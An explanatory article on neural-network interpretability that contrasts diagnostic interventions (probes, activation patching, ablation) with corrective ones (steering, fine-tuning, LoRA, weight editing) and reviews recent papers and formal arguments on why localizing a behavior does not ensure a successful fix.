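# Diagnostic and corrective interventions in neural network interpretability

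## What each intervention changes and what it is scored on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of the work on language models uses interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and records what happens to the output. Some interventions are for diagnosis, which means finding the part of the network that carries some information or causes some behavior. Others are for correction, which means making the network behave better. Both use almost the same tools, and many people expect a good diagnosis to yield a good correction. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a central working assumption of the field as the idea that researchers should find where in the network a behavior is determined and intervene there.

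Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, answers "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly in one prompt layout and incorrectly in another. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) ran the model on both layouts and copied internal values from the good run into the bad one to find which copy would correct the answer. Copying everything at a layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 produced the right answer in all 1,000 trials, while the same copy at layer 9 or layer 11 never worked. The reverse copy, from the bad run into the good one, produced the error every time. Sandoval calls this a "perfect surgical repair", and the obvious next step is to change layer 10.

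The 1,000 trials are close to one observation repeated, because they all use the same question at temperature 0, where a model always picks its top-scoring continuation. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of decimals. Three caused no error to begin with, and the fourth, 10.9 against 10.11, caused an error that the copy never fixed. The copy therefore repaired one of two failing questions, although the paper's text reports success on 80% of the pairs. The copy also requires a correct run of the same question, so anyone who can use it already has the right answer.

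The diagnosis may still be correct for this one question. But permanently changing the model so that it compares decimals correctly is a separate task, and the copying experiment doesn't show whether layer 10 is the right layer to change.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models of the transformer type split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines the vector at each position. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the name for this running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalization steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey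 of more than 200 papers, write the update at layer $l$ as

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + h_{\text{attn}}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + h_{\text{mlp}}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities, which are used to choose the model's next token.

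Weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes for one particular input. Sandoval copied activations, but permanently changing layer 10 requires changing weights. A *site* is any place where one can intervene: a layer, a head, a single neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or a set of weights. Findings about a site's activations do not automatically apply to its weights, because the activations also depend on all the computation before that site. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that the importance of an activation does not by itself show that the module's own parameters implement the capability.

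### Reading and testing a site

The gentlest tool changes nothing. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from activations. The procedure is to run the model on labelled examples, save the activations $z$ at one site, and fit

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_P z)$$

with the model itself frozen. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the property is *decodable* at that site. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take the case of refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. A good probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. It gives no support to the claim that the layer computes refusal.

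Activation patching is the method of the decimals experiment. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it to non-experts as three runs of the model. A source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads to "Paris". A target prompt that differs as little as possible, "The Colosseum is in", leads to "Rome". The third run uses the target prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and one token position replaced by the value from the source run. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. With $a_s$ for the activation at site $s$ and $m$ for some measure of the output, the effect of the patch is

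$$\Delta_s = m\big(f(x_{\text{target}};\ a_s \leftarrow a_s(x_{\text{source}}))\big) - m\big(f(x_{\text{target}})\big).$$

A common choice for $m$ is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers then repeat the patch for each site of interest and rank the sites by $\Delta_s$.

The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment shows. Researchers usually call the prompt that shows the behavior *clean* and the altered one *corrupted*. Copying clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) shows which sites are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying corrupted values into the clean run (noising) shows which sites the behavior needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the difference with two toy circuits. In the first, the output requires both components A and B. Restoring A alone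 doesn't bring the behavior back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. In the second, either component is enough, so restoring A alone brings the behavior back, and corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

Another of their toy examples concerns where to make a correction. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value in a corrupted run (denoising) is enough to bring back "Prize", because that value already includes the head's contribution. If the fault in a real model lay in the head, denoising could therefore still point to the neuron.

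Patching results also depend on choices that have little to do with the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results vary with how the prompt is corrupted and how the output is measured.

Ablation removes a site's contribution and needs no second prompt that resembles the first. It comes in three kinds:

- zero ablation, $a_s \leftarrow 0$;
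- mean ablation, $a_s \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a_s]$, the average over a dataset;
- resample ablation, $a_s \leftarrow a_s(x')$, the value from some other input $x'$.

When $x'$ is a matched corrupted prompt, resample ablation and noising are the same operation. Zero is the crudest replacement value, because later layers don't treat a zero activation as a missing one. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for reward models (models that score the responses of other models), lists zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair exists and warns that it pushes activations outside their normal range. Ablation can also understate a site's importance, because in some models backup heads compensate when another head is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

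### Changing what the model does

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation on prompts that elicit the wanted behavior, $\mu^{-}$ is the average on prompts that elicit its opposite, and $\alpha$ is a strength that people mostly set by trial and error. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Sandoval also tried steering on the decimals error, using eight neurons that were more active in the failing layout than in the working one, at strengths up to 10. It never worked, because most of the eight had nearly the same values in both runs. The comparison with the successful patch is loose, since that patch used the layer-10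 attention heads and not these neurons, but it is a first sign that success with one tool does not carry over to another, even on the same question.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the wanted behavior. An optimizer adjusts the weights $\theta$ step by step to reduce the loss $\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$. Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. One can also restrict it to chosen layers or heads, and this is where a diagnosis could come in useful. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

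$$W' = W + BA.$$

$B$ has a small number of columns, called the rank, and $A$ has the same number of rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

Weight editing also ends in changed weights, but it aims at one item, usually one fact, and computes the change instead of training on many examples. In the common version, the editor picks an MLP matrix $W$, records the vector $k$ that reaches it when the prompt mentions the subject of the fact, and finds an output $v^{*}$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edit is a small matrix $\Delta$ with

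$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v^{*},$$

chosen so that other inputs to $W$ change as little as possible. The best-known method, ROME, takes its choice of layer from a form of patching called causal tracing.

| Intervention | Held fixed | Changed | Source of the new value | Inputs for scoring | Duration | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | the whole model | nothing | none | labelled activations the probe has not seen | none | Can a classifier read the property here? |
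| Activation patching | weights, target prompt | activations at a site | another run | chosen pairs of prompts | one run | Does this site carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Ablation | weights, prompt | activations at a site | zero, an average or another input | prompts that show the behavior | one run, or for good if someone deletes the site | Does the behavior depend on this site? |
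| Steering | weights | activations at a site | a computed direction, with a tuned strength | chosen prompts for a test, new prompts for control | as long as someone keeps adding the direction | Does a push this way shift the behavior? |
| Full fine-tuning | the architecture | all weights | optimized on examples | new inputs | until further training | Can training produce the behavior? |
| LoRA | original weights | small added matrices | optimized on examples | new inputs | as long as the addition stays in place | Can a small update at these sites produce the behavior? |
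| Weight editing | nearly all weights | one or a few matrices | computed for one fact, partly by optimization | the fact, its paraphrases, other facts | until further training or editing | Can a small stored change alter this fact alone? |

### A chosen pair or every future input

The table has a row for each tool, but some tools can be used for both diagnosis and correction. Tang and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues describe, found neurons in a multilingual model that are active mainly for one language. Setting those neurons to zero and observing that the model gets worse at that language is diagnostic because it shows that language-specific regions exist. Setting the Chinese neurons to zero so that the model writes in English is a way to control its output. The survey notes that the operations are mechanically similar but have different objectives. Steering can also serve both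 purposes. A researcher may add a direction to find out whether it affects refusal, and a company may add it to every conversation so that the model refuses more.

What separates the two uses is the set of inputs that counts. A patch gets its score on prompts the researcher has picked, usually in matched pairs, with the right answer known in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that patching makes no statement about behavior outside the prompts in the experiment. A correction gets its score on inputs that nobody has picked, including the many that the model already handles well. Write $f'$ for the corrected model, $e$ for the original error rate, $r$ for the share of wrong outputs that the correction turns right, and $d$ for the share of right outputs that it turns wrong. Accuracy then changes by

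$$e\,r - (1 - e)\,d.$$

If a model errs on 5% of inputs, a correction that repairs 80% of those errors but spoils 5% of the right answers gains 4 points of accuracy and loses 4.75, a net loss of 0.75. The more accurate the original model, the smaller the fraction of right answers a correction can spoil before it lowers overall accuracy. A study that tests its correction only on failures does not measure this fraction, $d$.

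Diagnostic experiments often have a second advantage in that they may choose the site after seeing the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studies questions that chain two facts together. It feeds a hidden state from a later layer back in at an earlier one, and counts a success if any of the layer pairs it tries yields the correct answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) applies a similar standard to reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. For almost every question, at least one state from the written reasoning gives the right answer when patched into a run that answers directly, even where the reasoning itself ended in a wrong one. This is more than luck, since only 20.7% still worked when random vectors of the same length replaced the successful patches. The result is good evidence that the information is present, but it is incomplete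 as a repair because someone has to know the answer to know which patch to use.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two models on 25 reasoning tasks. For each question, they patched the hidden states from the model's written reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled a state *recovering* if the resulting answer matched the answer key and *failed* otherwise. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of states recovered the answer on average. They then built a direction for each question by subtracting half the mean of the failed states from the mean of the recovering states. Before the model began to answer, they rotated its last hidden state onto this direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

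Then they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task and applied that average to every question. Accuracy was 46%, the same as with no intervention, and it did not improve even on the questions that had supplied the directions. Yet some pattern did hold across questions, since a probe trained on some questions could distinguish recovering from failed states on others, with an average score of 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 85% figure depends on having the answer key for every question, which isn't available when a user asks a new one. Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training a model to predict the right direction from the prompt alone. If that works, the diagnosis will have led to a correction.

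A gap between patching and training can remain even when the researcher has plenty of inputs and fixes the sites beforehand. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) compares a base model with a copy fine-tuned on one subject, and separates three goals that people often conflate: finding the components that carry the fine-tuned copy's advantage, recovering the advantage by patching those components into the base model, and training only those components to get the same advantage. The patched model, which Asiaee calls a chimera, combines the base model's weights with activations from the fine-tuned copy. Training may be unable to produce those activations from the components' own weights, and Asiaee's bound on the result includes a separate term for this.

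Joshi and colleagues place these distinctions on the ladder of causation, whose levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. A probe gives evidence of association. Patching and steering give evidence about an intervention, under the conditions of the test. Claiming that something is *the* refusal mechanism, or that a result will hold against a new jailbreak, requires more than either kind of evidence. In a pilot annotation of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They attribute this more to loose vocabulary than to bad findings, which seems fair, because it is easy to write "this head encodes the answer" after a successful patch.

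### What a correction has to pass

A repair is useful to a user if it corrects wrong outputs, works on new inputs, and leaves correct outputs unchanged. If it is meant to remove something from the model, the removal should also last through further training. Few diagnostic experiments test more than one of these four properties.

A correction has to make the model give the right answer, not just move it away from the wrong one. The logit difference can mislead here. If the right answer has a logit of 2 and the wrong one 8, an intervention that damages the model might lower them to 1 and 3. The difference improves from −6 to −2, even though the right answer's logit has fallen and the wrong answer still ranks higher. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case in particular, because a confidently wrong model gives the wrong answer a high logit, which almost any damage will lower. They advise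 checking each answer's logit separately. In an extreme case, Sandoval's whole-layer patches replaced the claim about 9.11 with gibberish.

A repair generalizes if it holds on inputs that weren't used to make it, which should include at least paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues list published failures to generalize, including edits that revert when someone rewords the prompt and steering directions that lose their calibration outside the data they were derived from. How broadly a repair should generalize depends on its purpose. An edit to one fact should cover rewordings of that fact and whatever follows from it. A repair of decimal comparison should work for decimals in general, so fixing only one of two failing pairs falls well short.

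Collateral damage is the term $d$ in the formula above, together with any loss of general ability. To measure it, researchers apply the correction to inputs that were fine before. Agarwal and colleagues did this for a steering direction that removes mistaken minus signs from a model's algebra, and found that it also broke answers in which the minus sign was right. Asiaee uses a related quantity to choose components, subtracting a penalty for every change in behavior outside the target subject. That penalty uses absolute values, so it treats an improvement elsewhere the same as a loss. This makes sense for a diagnosis that looks for components specific to one subject, but it would be odd to penalize a correction for also improving the model elsewhere.

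Zhang and colleagues rate optimized weight changes as low in side effects, and steering and ablation as moderate, because many weight-changing methods include a term in their objective that preserves old behavior. This rating follows from how people design the methods. Zhang and colleagues also say that such methods depend on accurate localization, an empirical claim that one could test by applying the same method at sites the diagnosis did not pick and comparing the results.

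Resistance to later retraining matters most when the purpose is removal, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model whose weights anyone can download. To test for it, researchers fine-tune the corrected model briefly on related or even unrelated text and check whether the old behavior returns. If it returns after far less training than it would take to teach from scratch, the correction probably blocked one route to the knowledge but left the knowledge in the weights. Steering is even weaker here, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without adding the steering direction. The test matters less for a fact that has gone out of date, since nobody is trying to bring the old answer back.

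## Formal arguments about when a diagnosis carries over to a correction

Suppose a model has to write a plus or a minus sign in the middle of a calculation. Three components, A, B and C, each contribute a number, and the model writes "minus" whenever

$$L = A + B + C - 2$$

is above 0. On one input the right sign is plus, but A = B = 3 and C = 0. This gives L = 4, and the model wrongly writes "minus". On a comparison input, where the model correctly writes "plus", all three components are 0 and L = −2.

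A researcher now patches values from the comparison run into the failing run. Copying only A or only B lowers L to 1, which is still above 0, so the answer stays the same. Copying C has no effect because C is 0 in both runs. Copying A and B together lowers L to −2, and the model writes "plus". A and B are redundant because either one is enough to keep the answer wrong. Real models can be much more redundant. Agarwal and colleagues found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, writes the sign across about 15 layers and hardly responds to an edit that works on other models.

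So the diagnosis is that A and B cause the error and C does not. But a correction can use values that occur in neither run. For example, setting A alone to −3 gives L = −2, and setting C alone to −5 gives L = −1. Both edits flip the answer to "plus", even though C carries no information about what distinguishes the two inputs. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result in a real model, where optimized edits to 16 randomly chosen attention heads steered the model about as well as edits to the heads that a diagnosis had linked to truthfulness.

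Now take a third input on which A = B = 3 and C = 0 again, but "minus" is the right answer.

| Change | L | Failing input (should be "plus") | Third input (should be "minus") |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | wrong | right |
| A patched to 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| C patched to 0 | 4 | wrong | right |
| A and B patched to 0 | −2 | right | wrong |
| A set to −3 | −2 | right | wrong |
| C set to −5 | −1 | right | wrong |

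Every edit that fixes the failing input breaks the third one, including the joint patch, which the diagnosis supports. This is unavoidable because the two inputs have identical values at all three sites, so a fixed edit affects both in the same way. All three edits change the answer, but none is a repair. A repair would have to use something that differs between the two inputs, perhaps in the earlier layers that A and B read from. It could even be made at C. If the distinguishing information reaches C, training could make C output −6 on inputs like the first and 0 on inputs like the third. Patching would not reveal this because it only tests what C contributes now.

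### From a patch to a trained adapter

Asiaee gives conditions under which a diagnosis does carry over to a correction. As described earlier, the setup has a base model, a fine-tuned copy (the specialist), and a chimera that runs the base model with the specialist's activations at a chosen set of sites $S$.

In the ideal case, fine-tuning changed the computations of only a few components. Patching all of them then reproduces the specialist exactly on every input, including all of its side effects. The proof goes through the network in order, from input to output. A changed component has the specialist's value because the patch puts it there. An unchanged component has it too, because it computes the same function in both models and its inputs already match the specialist's.

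The condition is easy to violate. Asiaee fine-tuned only three heads of a small transformer, and patching the best set of three recovered 71% of the improvement. The patch acted before each head's output matrix, which fine-tuning had also changed. In a small linear model that met the condition, patching recovered 100% of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so patching a few components can usually only approximate the fine-tuned model.

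For the approximate case, let $\psi$ be a score such as the log-probability of the right answer, $P_S$ the chimera and $f_0$ the base model. Then

$$\psi(P_S) - \psi(f_0) = \sum_{m \in S} \langle g_{m,S}, \Delta_m \rangle + R_S, \qquad |R_S| \le \tfrac{1}{2} H \lVert \Delta_S \rVert^2.$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the change that the patch makes to component $m$, $g_{m,S}$ is how sensitive the score is to that component, and $H$ is the largest curvature of the score between the old values and the new ones. Scoring the components separately and adding the results can give the wrong total, because the sensitivity $g_{m,S}$ depends on which other components are in the set. In a chain $u \to v \to z$ where each value copies the one before it and the score is $z$, raising either $u$ or $v$ alone by 1 raises the score by 1. The separate scores add up to 2, but patching both raises the score by only 1,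 because the new value at $v$ overwrites the one copied from $u$. Asiaee therefore uses single-site scores only to rank candidates and then measures the chosen sets directly.

None of this involves training. For training, Asiaee proves a bound on a localized adapter, meaning a version of the base model in which only weights near $S$ have changed. If $\tilde\theta$ is the adapter and $\theta_e$ the specialist, then

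$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde\theta) \le \mathcal{R}(\theta_e) + K\,(\delta_{\text{patch}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}).$$

- $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk, the average loss over the specialist's subject.
- $\delta_{\text{patch}}$ is the patching gap, the average distance between the chimera's outputs and the specialist's. Outputs here are vectors of logits.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the approximation gap, an upper limit on the average distance between the adapter's outputs and the chimera's.
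- $K$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the outputs. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens, $K = \sqrt{2}$ is enough.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct way. On any input,

$$\lVert f_{\tilde\theta} - f_{\theta_e} \rVert \le \lVert f_{\tilde\theta} - P_S \rVert + \lVert P_S - f_{\theta_e} \rVert.$$

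The average of the right-hand side over inputs is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \delta_{\text{patch}}$. Multiplying by $K$ turns a distance between outputs into a difference in loss.

A good diagnosis makes the patching gap small but doesn't reduce the approximation gap, which depends on what the trainable weights near $S$ can compute from their inputs. With a patching gap of 0.1 and an approximation gap of 2, the bound is too loose to be useful because it allows the adapter's loss to exceed the specialist's by almost 3.

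As an extreme case, suppose fine-tuning leaves the final conversion to logits unchanged, and the specialist's entire residual stream after the last layer is patched into the base model. The patching gap is then exactly zero, whatever the specialist learned and wherever in the network it learned it. This does not show that training only the last layer can teach a model medicine, because the patch supplies the output of all the specialist's layers, while an adapter in the last layer has to work with what the base model's earlier layers produce.

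The theorem also assumes that a suitable adapter exists, but training may not find it. For a trained adapter, Asiaee adds two terms to the bound, $2\eta$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Here $\eta$ limits how far the training loss can differ from the true risk, and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is how far the optimizer stops short of the best available training loss. Patching measures none of the last three terms. In the language-model experiments, Asiaee did not measure the patching gap either, only how much of the specialist's score patching recovered. These quantities differ because a chimera can beat the specialist's score without matching its outputs. On biomedical questions, for example, patching five components recovered 103% of the specialist's improvement. In the same paper's LoRA trials, the blocks that patching selected trained about as well as random ones.

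The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a large patching gap doesn't rule a site out. In the three-component model, a specialist could avoid the error because its A and B drop to 0 on inputs of the failing kind. Patching C from this specialist changes nothing, so on the failing input the chimera's L is still 4 while the specialist's is −2, a patching gap of 6. If C is instead trained to output −6 on such inputs, the adapter's L is −2, the same as the specialist's. Its L is 6 away from the chimera's, so the bound allows an excess loss of up to 12$K$, but the true excess is 0.

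Asiaee also gives a guarantee that involves no patching. Keep only the part of the specialist's weight change that lies near $S$ and discard the rest, $\Delta\theta_{\text{out}}$. The risk then rises by at most

$$\gamma \lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{out}} \rVert + \tfrac{\beta}{2} \lVert \Delta\theta_{\text{out}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ limits the slope of the risk at the specialist's weights and $\beta$ limits its curvature. If fine-tuning hardly moved the weights elsewhere, discarding those moves costs little. This condition needs a finished specialist, though, and someone who has one may not need the adapter.

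*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in language-model agents, describes a search across five model families for a quick test that predicts, before any training, whether a localized correction will work. None of the quick measurements in the study predicted whether localized editing would beat imitation (training on examples of the wanted behavior).

### What patching one site at a time can miss

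All of this assumes the diagnosis is correct. But most diagnoses come from patching one site at a time, which misses some causes.

In the three-component model, patching A alone did not change the answer, but it still lowered L by 3 because the contributions add. If A + B is replaced with 2·max(A, B), L is still 4 on the failing input and −2 on the comparison input, but patching either A or B alone leaves L at exactly 4. Only patching both reveals that they matter. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it alone, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause.

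It is less certain how often this happens in language models. Mueller points out that networks are highly redundant, since people can prune them heavily without losing much performance, but concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated exactly this in a large model. Several causes of one effect usually add up, and then each can still be detected. Backup heads are easier to find, because researchers can ablate the known head and look again. Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic.

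The direction of copying matters as well. In the max version, putting A = 3 into the comparison run raises L from −2 to 4, the full effect, while removing A from the failing run does nothing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two measurements is always an interaction between the patched component and the rest of the model. Write $x$ for the input that shows the behavior, $x'$ for the comparison input, and $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the output on $x$ with component $M$ at its value from $x'$. The effect of removing $M$ from the run on $x$ (noising) equals the effect of inserting it into the run on $x'$ (denoising) plus

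$$\text{INT} = Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x').$$

In the max version, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 − 2 = −6, which added to the denoising effect of 6 gives a noising effect of 0. In the additive version, it is 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the noising and denoising effects are equal. The interaction is also zero if the change of input doesn't affect the component, or doesn't affect anything else that feeds the output.

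Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising on several tasks. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). They also tested a well-studied task in which the prompt mentions Mary and John, says that John gave a drink to someone, and stops where the model should supply "Mary". With a less similar comparison prompt on this task, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

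In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the missing name had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.6 logits, but its noising effect was only 0.3, ranking twelfth. Four backup heads with a similar role ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising. Switching to denoising doesn't solve this, because heads that detect the repeated name then drop in the ranking, since the comparison prompt has no repeated name for them to detect.

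A more serious problem for corrections is that a site's effect can change sign when other sites change. Earlier research had identified 26 heads as the circuit for the names task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the other 118 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.44 logits when the 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were already ablated. A correction also changes the model, so a score measured before the correction may have the wrong sign afterwards.

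Automated searches can make this problem worse when they test sites in sequence and discard each one that seems to have no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where the output needs two inputs at once. When the search restores the first input, the output doesn't change, so the search drops that input from the circuit but leaves it restored. Restoring the second input then brings the behavior back, so the circuit includes only the second input. If the search tests the inputs in the opposite order, the circuit includes only the first.

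Tracing a fault backwards from a known site can find the source of a bad activation, but correcting that source may not correct the output. Mueller borrows the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component in a network may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the answer, while changing the first has almost no effect on the answer.

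Benchmarks may understate these problems. Researchers often test localization methods on small transformers compiled from a known program, so that the correct answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found no measurable interaction in 99 of them.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out which interactions can stay hidden. Let $a$ be the output of an early site and $b$ the output of a later site that reads from it. Patching the early site lets the later one recompute, say to $b = ma + c$. Patching the later site leaves the early one at its normal value $a_0$. All single-site experiments together therefore cover just two lines in the plane of possible pairs $(a, b)$, and the expression

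$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero on both. Take any theory of how the answer depends on $a$ and $b$, and add any multiple of $g$. The new theory fits every single-site measurement exactly as well as the old one, but predicts something different when both sites change independently.

Kadu and colleagues count how many such alternatives exist when the theories are polynomials of degree 3 or less. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 free coefficients. Each line fixes 4 numbers, and the lines share one point, so single-site patching determines 7 coefficients and leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, it determines 16 of 56 coefficients and leaves 71.4% undetermined. Patching the sites jointly, using every combination of four values per site, determines all the coefficients.

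Those percentages apply to straight-line connections between sites. If the connection is a normalization step, only interactions of degree 5 or higher can be hidden. If it is a softmax (the function that sets attention weights) or a gate, no polynomial interaction can be hidden. These results are for idealized connections, so a full transformer may have no perfectly hidden interactions.

Kadu and colleagues analyzed 185 runs of trained models (GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), each using a pair of attention-layer outputs. In every run, single-site patching was at least somewhat sensitive to every interaction in the cubic class. But in 171 runs, joint patching was more than ten times as sensitive (in mean square) to the interaction $g$ as single-site patching was. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger for $g$ than for 95% of random directions. They chose the analysis after inspecting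 the data. The runs also share tasks and prompts, so they aren't 185 independent pieces of evidence. The ratios measure how well an experiment could detect an interaction and don't show whether the models contain one.

They therefore propose a direct test with four measurements. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the output when the early head has value $u$ and the later head has value $v$, with 0 standing for a head's normal value. Then compute

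$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0).$$

If $T$ is zero, the later head's effect is the same before and after the early head changes. Ordinary patching measures only the last two terms. Measuring the first two requires holding the later head at a chosen value while the early head changes.

On the names task in GPT-2 small, the results supported single-site patching. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small interaction. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, mostly because the values for those heads were too close to rounding error. Kadu and colleagues still call the result exploratory.

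Vaidyanathan and colleagues, by contrast, found large interactions in the same circuit, perhaps because they tested something different. They examined how one head's effect depends on everything else that changes with the prompt, whereas Kadu and colleagues fixed the outputs of two heads and tested whether their effects add. Fixing the outputs also excludes the main way the early heads are thought to work, which is by changing what the later heads write. A correction at the early heads would normally let the later ones recompute, so the small value of $T$ provides only limited reassurance.

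### Steering as a control handle

With steering, the inference often runs the other way, from a successful change in behavior to a diagnosis. Someone finds a direction that reliably makes a model refuse more and concludes that the model has a refusal variable. Joshi and colleagues reject this step on the basis of the causal ladder, where evidence from one level cannot by itself support a claim on a higher one. A steering experiment shows that

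$$p\big(y \mid \text{do}(h := h + \alpha v)\big)$$

changes with the strength $\alpha$, where $h$ is an activation, $v$ the steering direction, $y$ the output, and "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. That makes $v$ a control handle. To call it a represented variable is to claim that the model's own computation uses this direction for refusal when nobody is steering. In the three-component model, C is a perfectly good handle on the sign, yet the model doesn't use it to choose between the two inputs.

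Intervening on a direction can change a model's behavior even if the direction mixes several concepts or the intervention works through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would support the stronger claim that the direction corresponds to a real variable in the model: it works on other kinds of data, it affects little besides the concept, and combining it with other interventions gives the results expected of such a variable.

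Joshi and colleagues also discuss an objection from Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability methods by whether they succeed on well-chosen test tasks. On that view, it hardly matters whether the handle is a variable. They reply that success on a test task is little evidence of what happens on other inputs unless it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. The objection seems partly right for corrections. Setting C to −5 fails on the third input, and anyone can find this out by running that input, without a theory of representation. The theory matters more for cases that nobody can test beforehand, such as a jailbreak that doesn't exist yet.

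Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument with linear algebra. For a small push, the logits $o$ change approximately as

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$ records how each logit responds to small changes in the activations. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and the two vectors have the same effect. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well, and success with one of them doesn't single out the direction that the model itself uses. The matrix $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, however. Two vectors that are equivalent on the test prompts may act differently on others, which for a correction would mean different collateral damage.

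Their experiments on two models are less convincing than the algebra. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector made little difference, but a random vector that short would often make little difference anyway. They also compared two standard ways of computing a steering vector. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet the sentiment of the outputs was nearly the same. That fits their argument, but it would also happen if neither vector affected sentiment much.

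An edit can change a variable that the model uses without changing the components that update that variable. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies a model that tracks a changing state in two tasks built on the algebraic groups $Q_8$ and $D_8$. An edit in one or two of 3,584 dimensions changed the stored state in both tasks. Ablating a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect for $Q_8$. For $D_8$, ablating any single component removed at most 24%, and ablating a route of four connections removed 68.7%. Overwriting the state once would be about equally easy in both tasks, but lastingly repairing how the model updates it would probably involve changes in more places for $D_8$.

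Some corrections may therefore need a more exact diagnosis than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering requires only finding the right subspace, a group of directions in which related concepts may be mixed together, while editing a piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. They leave open which standard is enough in practice.

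## Fact editing compared with causal tracing, fact by fact

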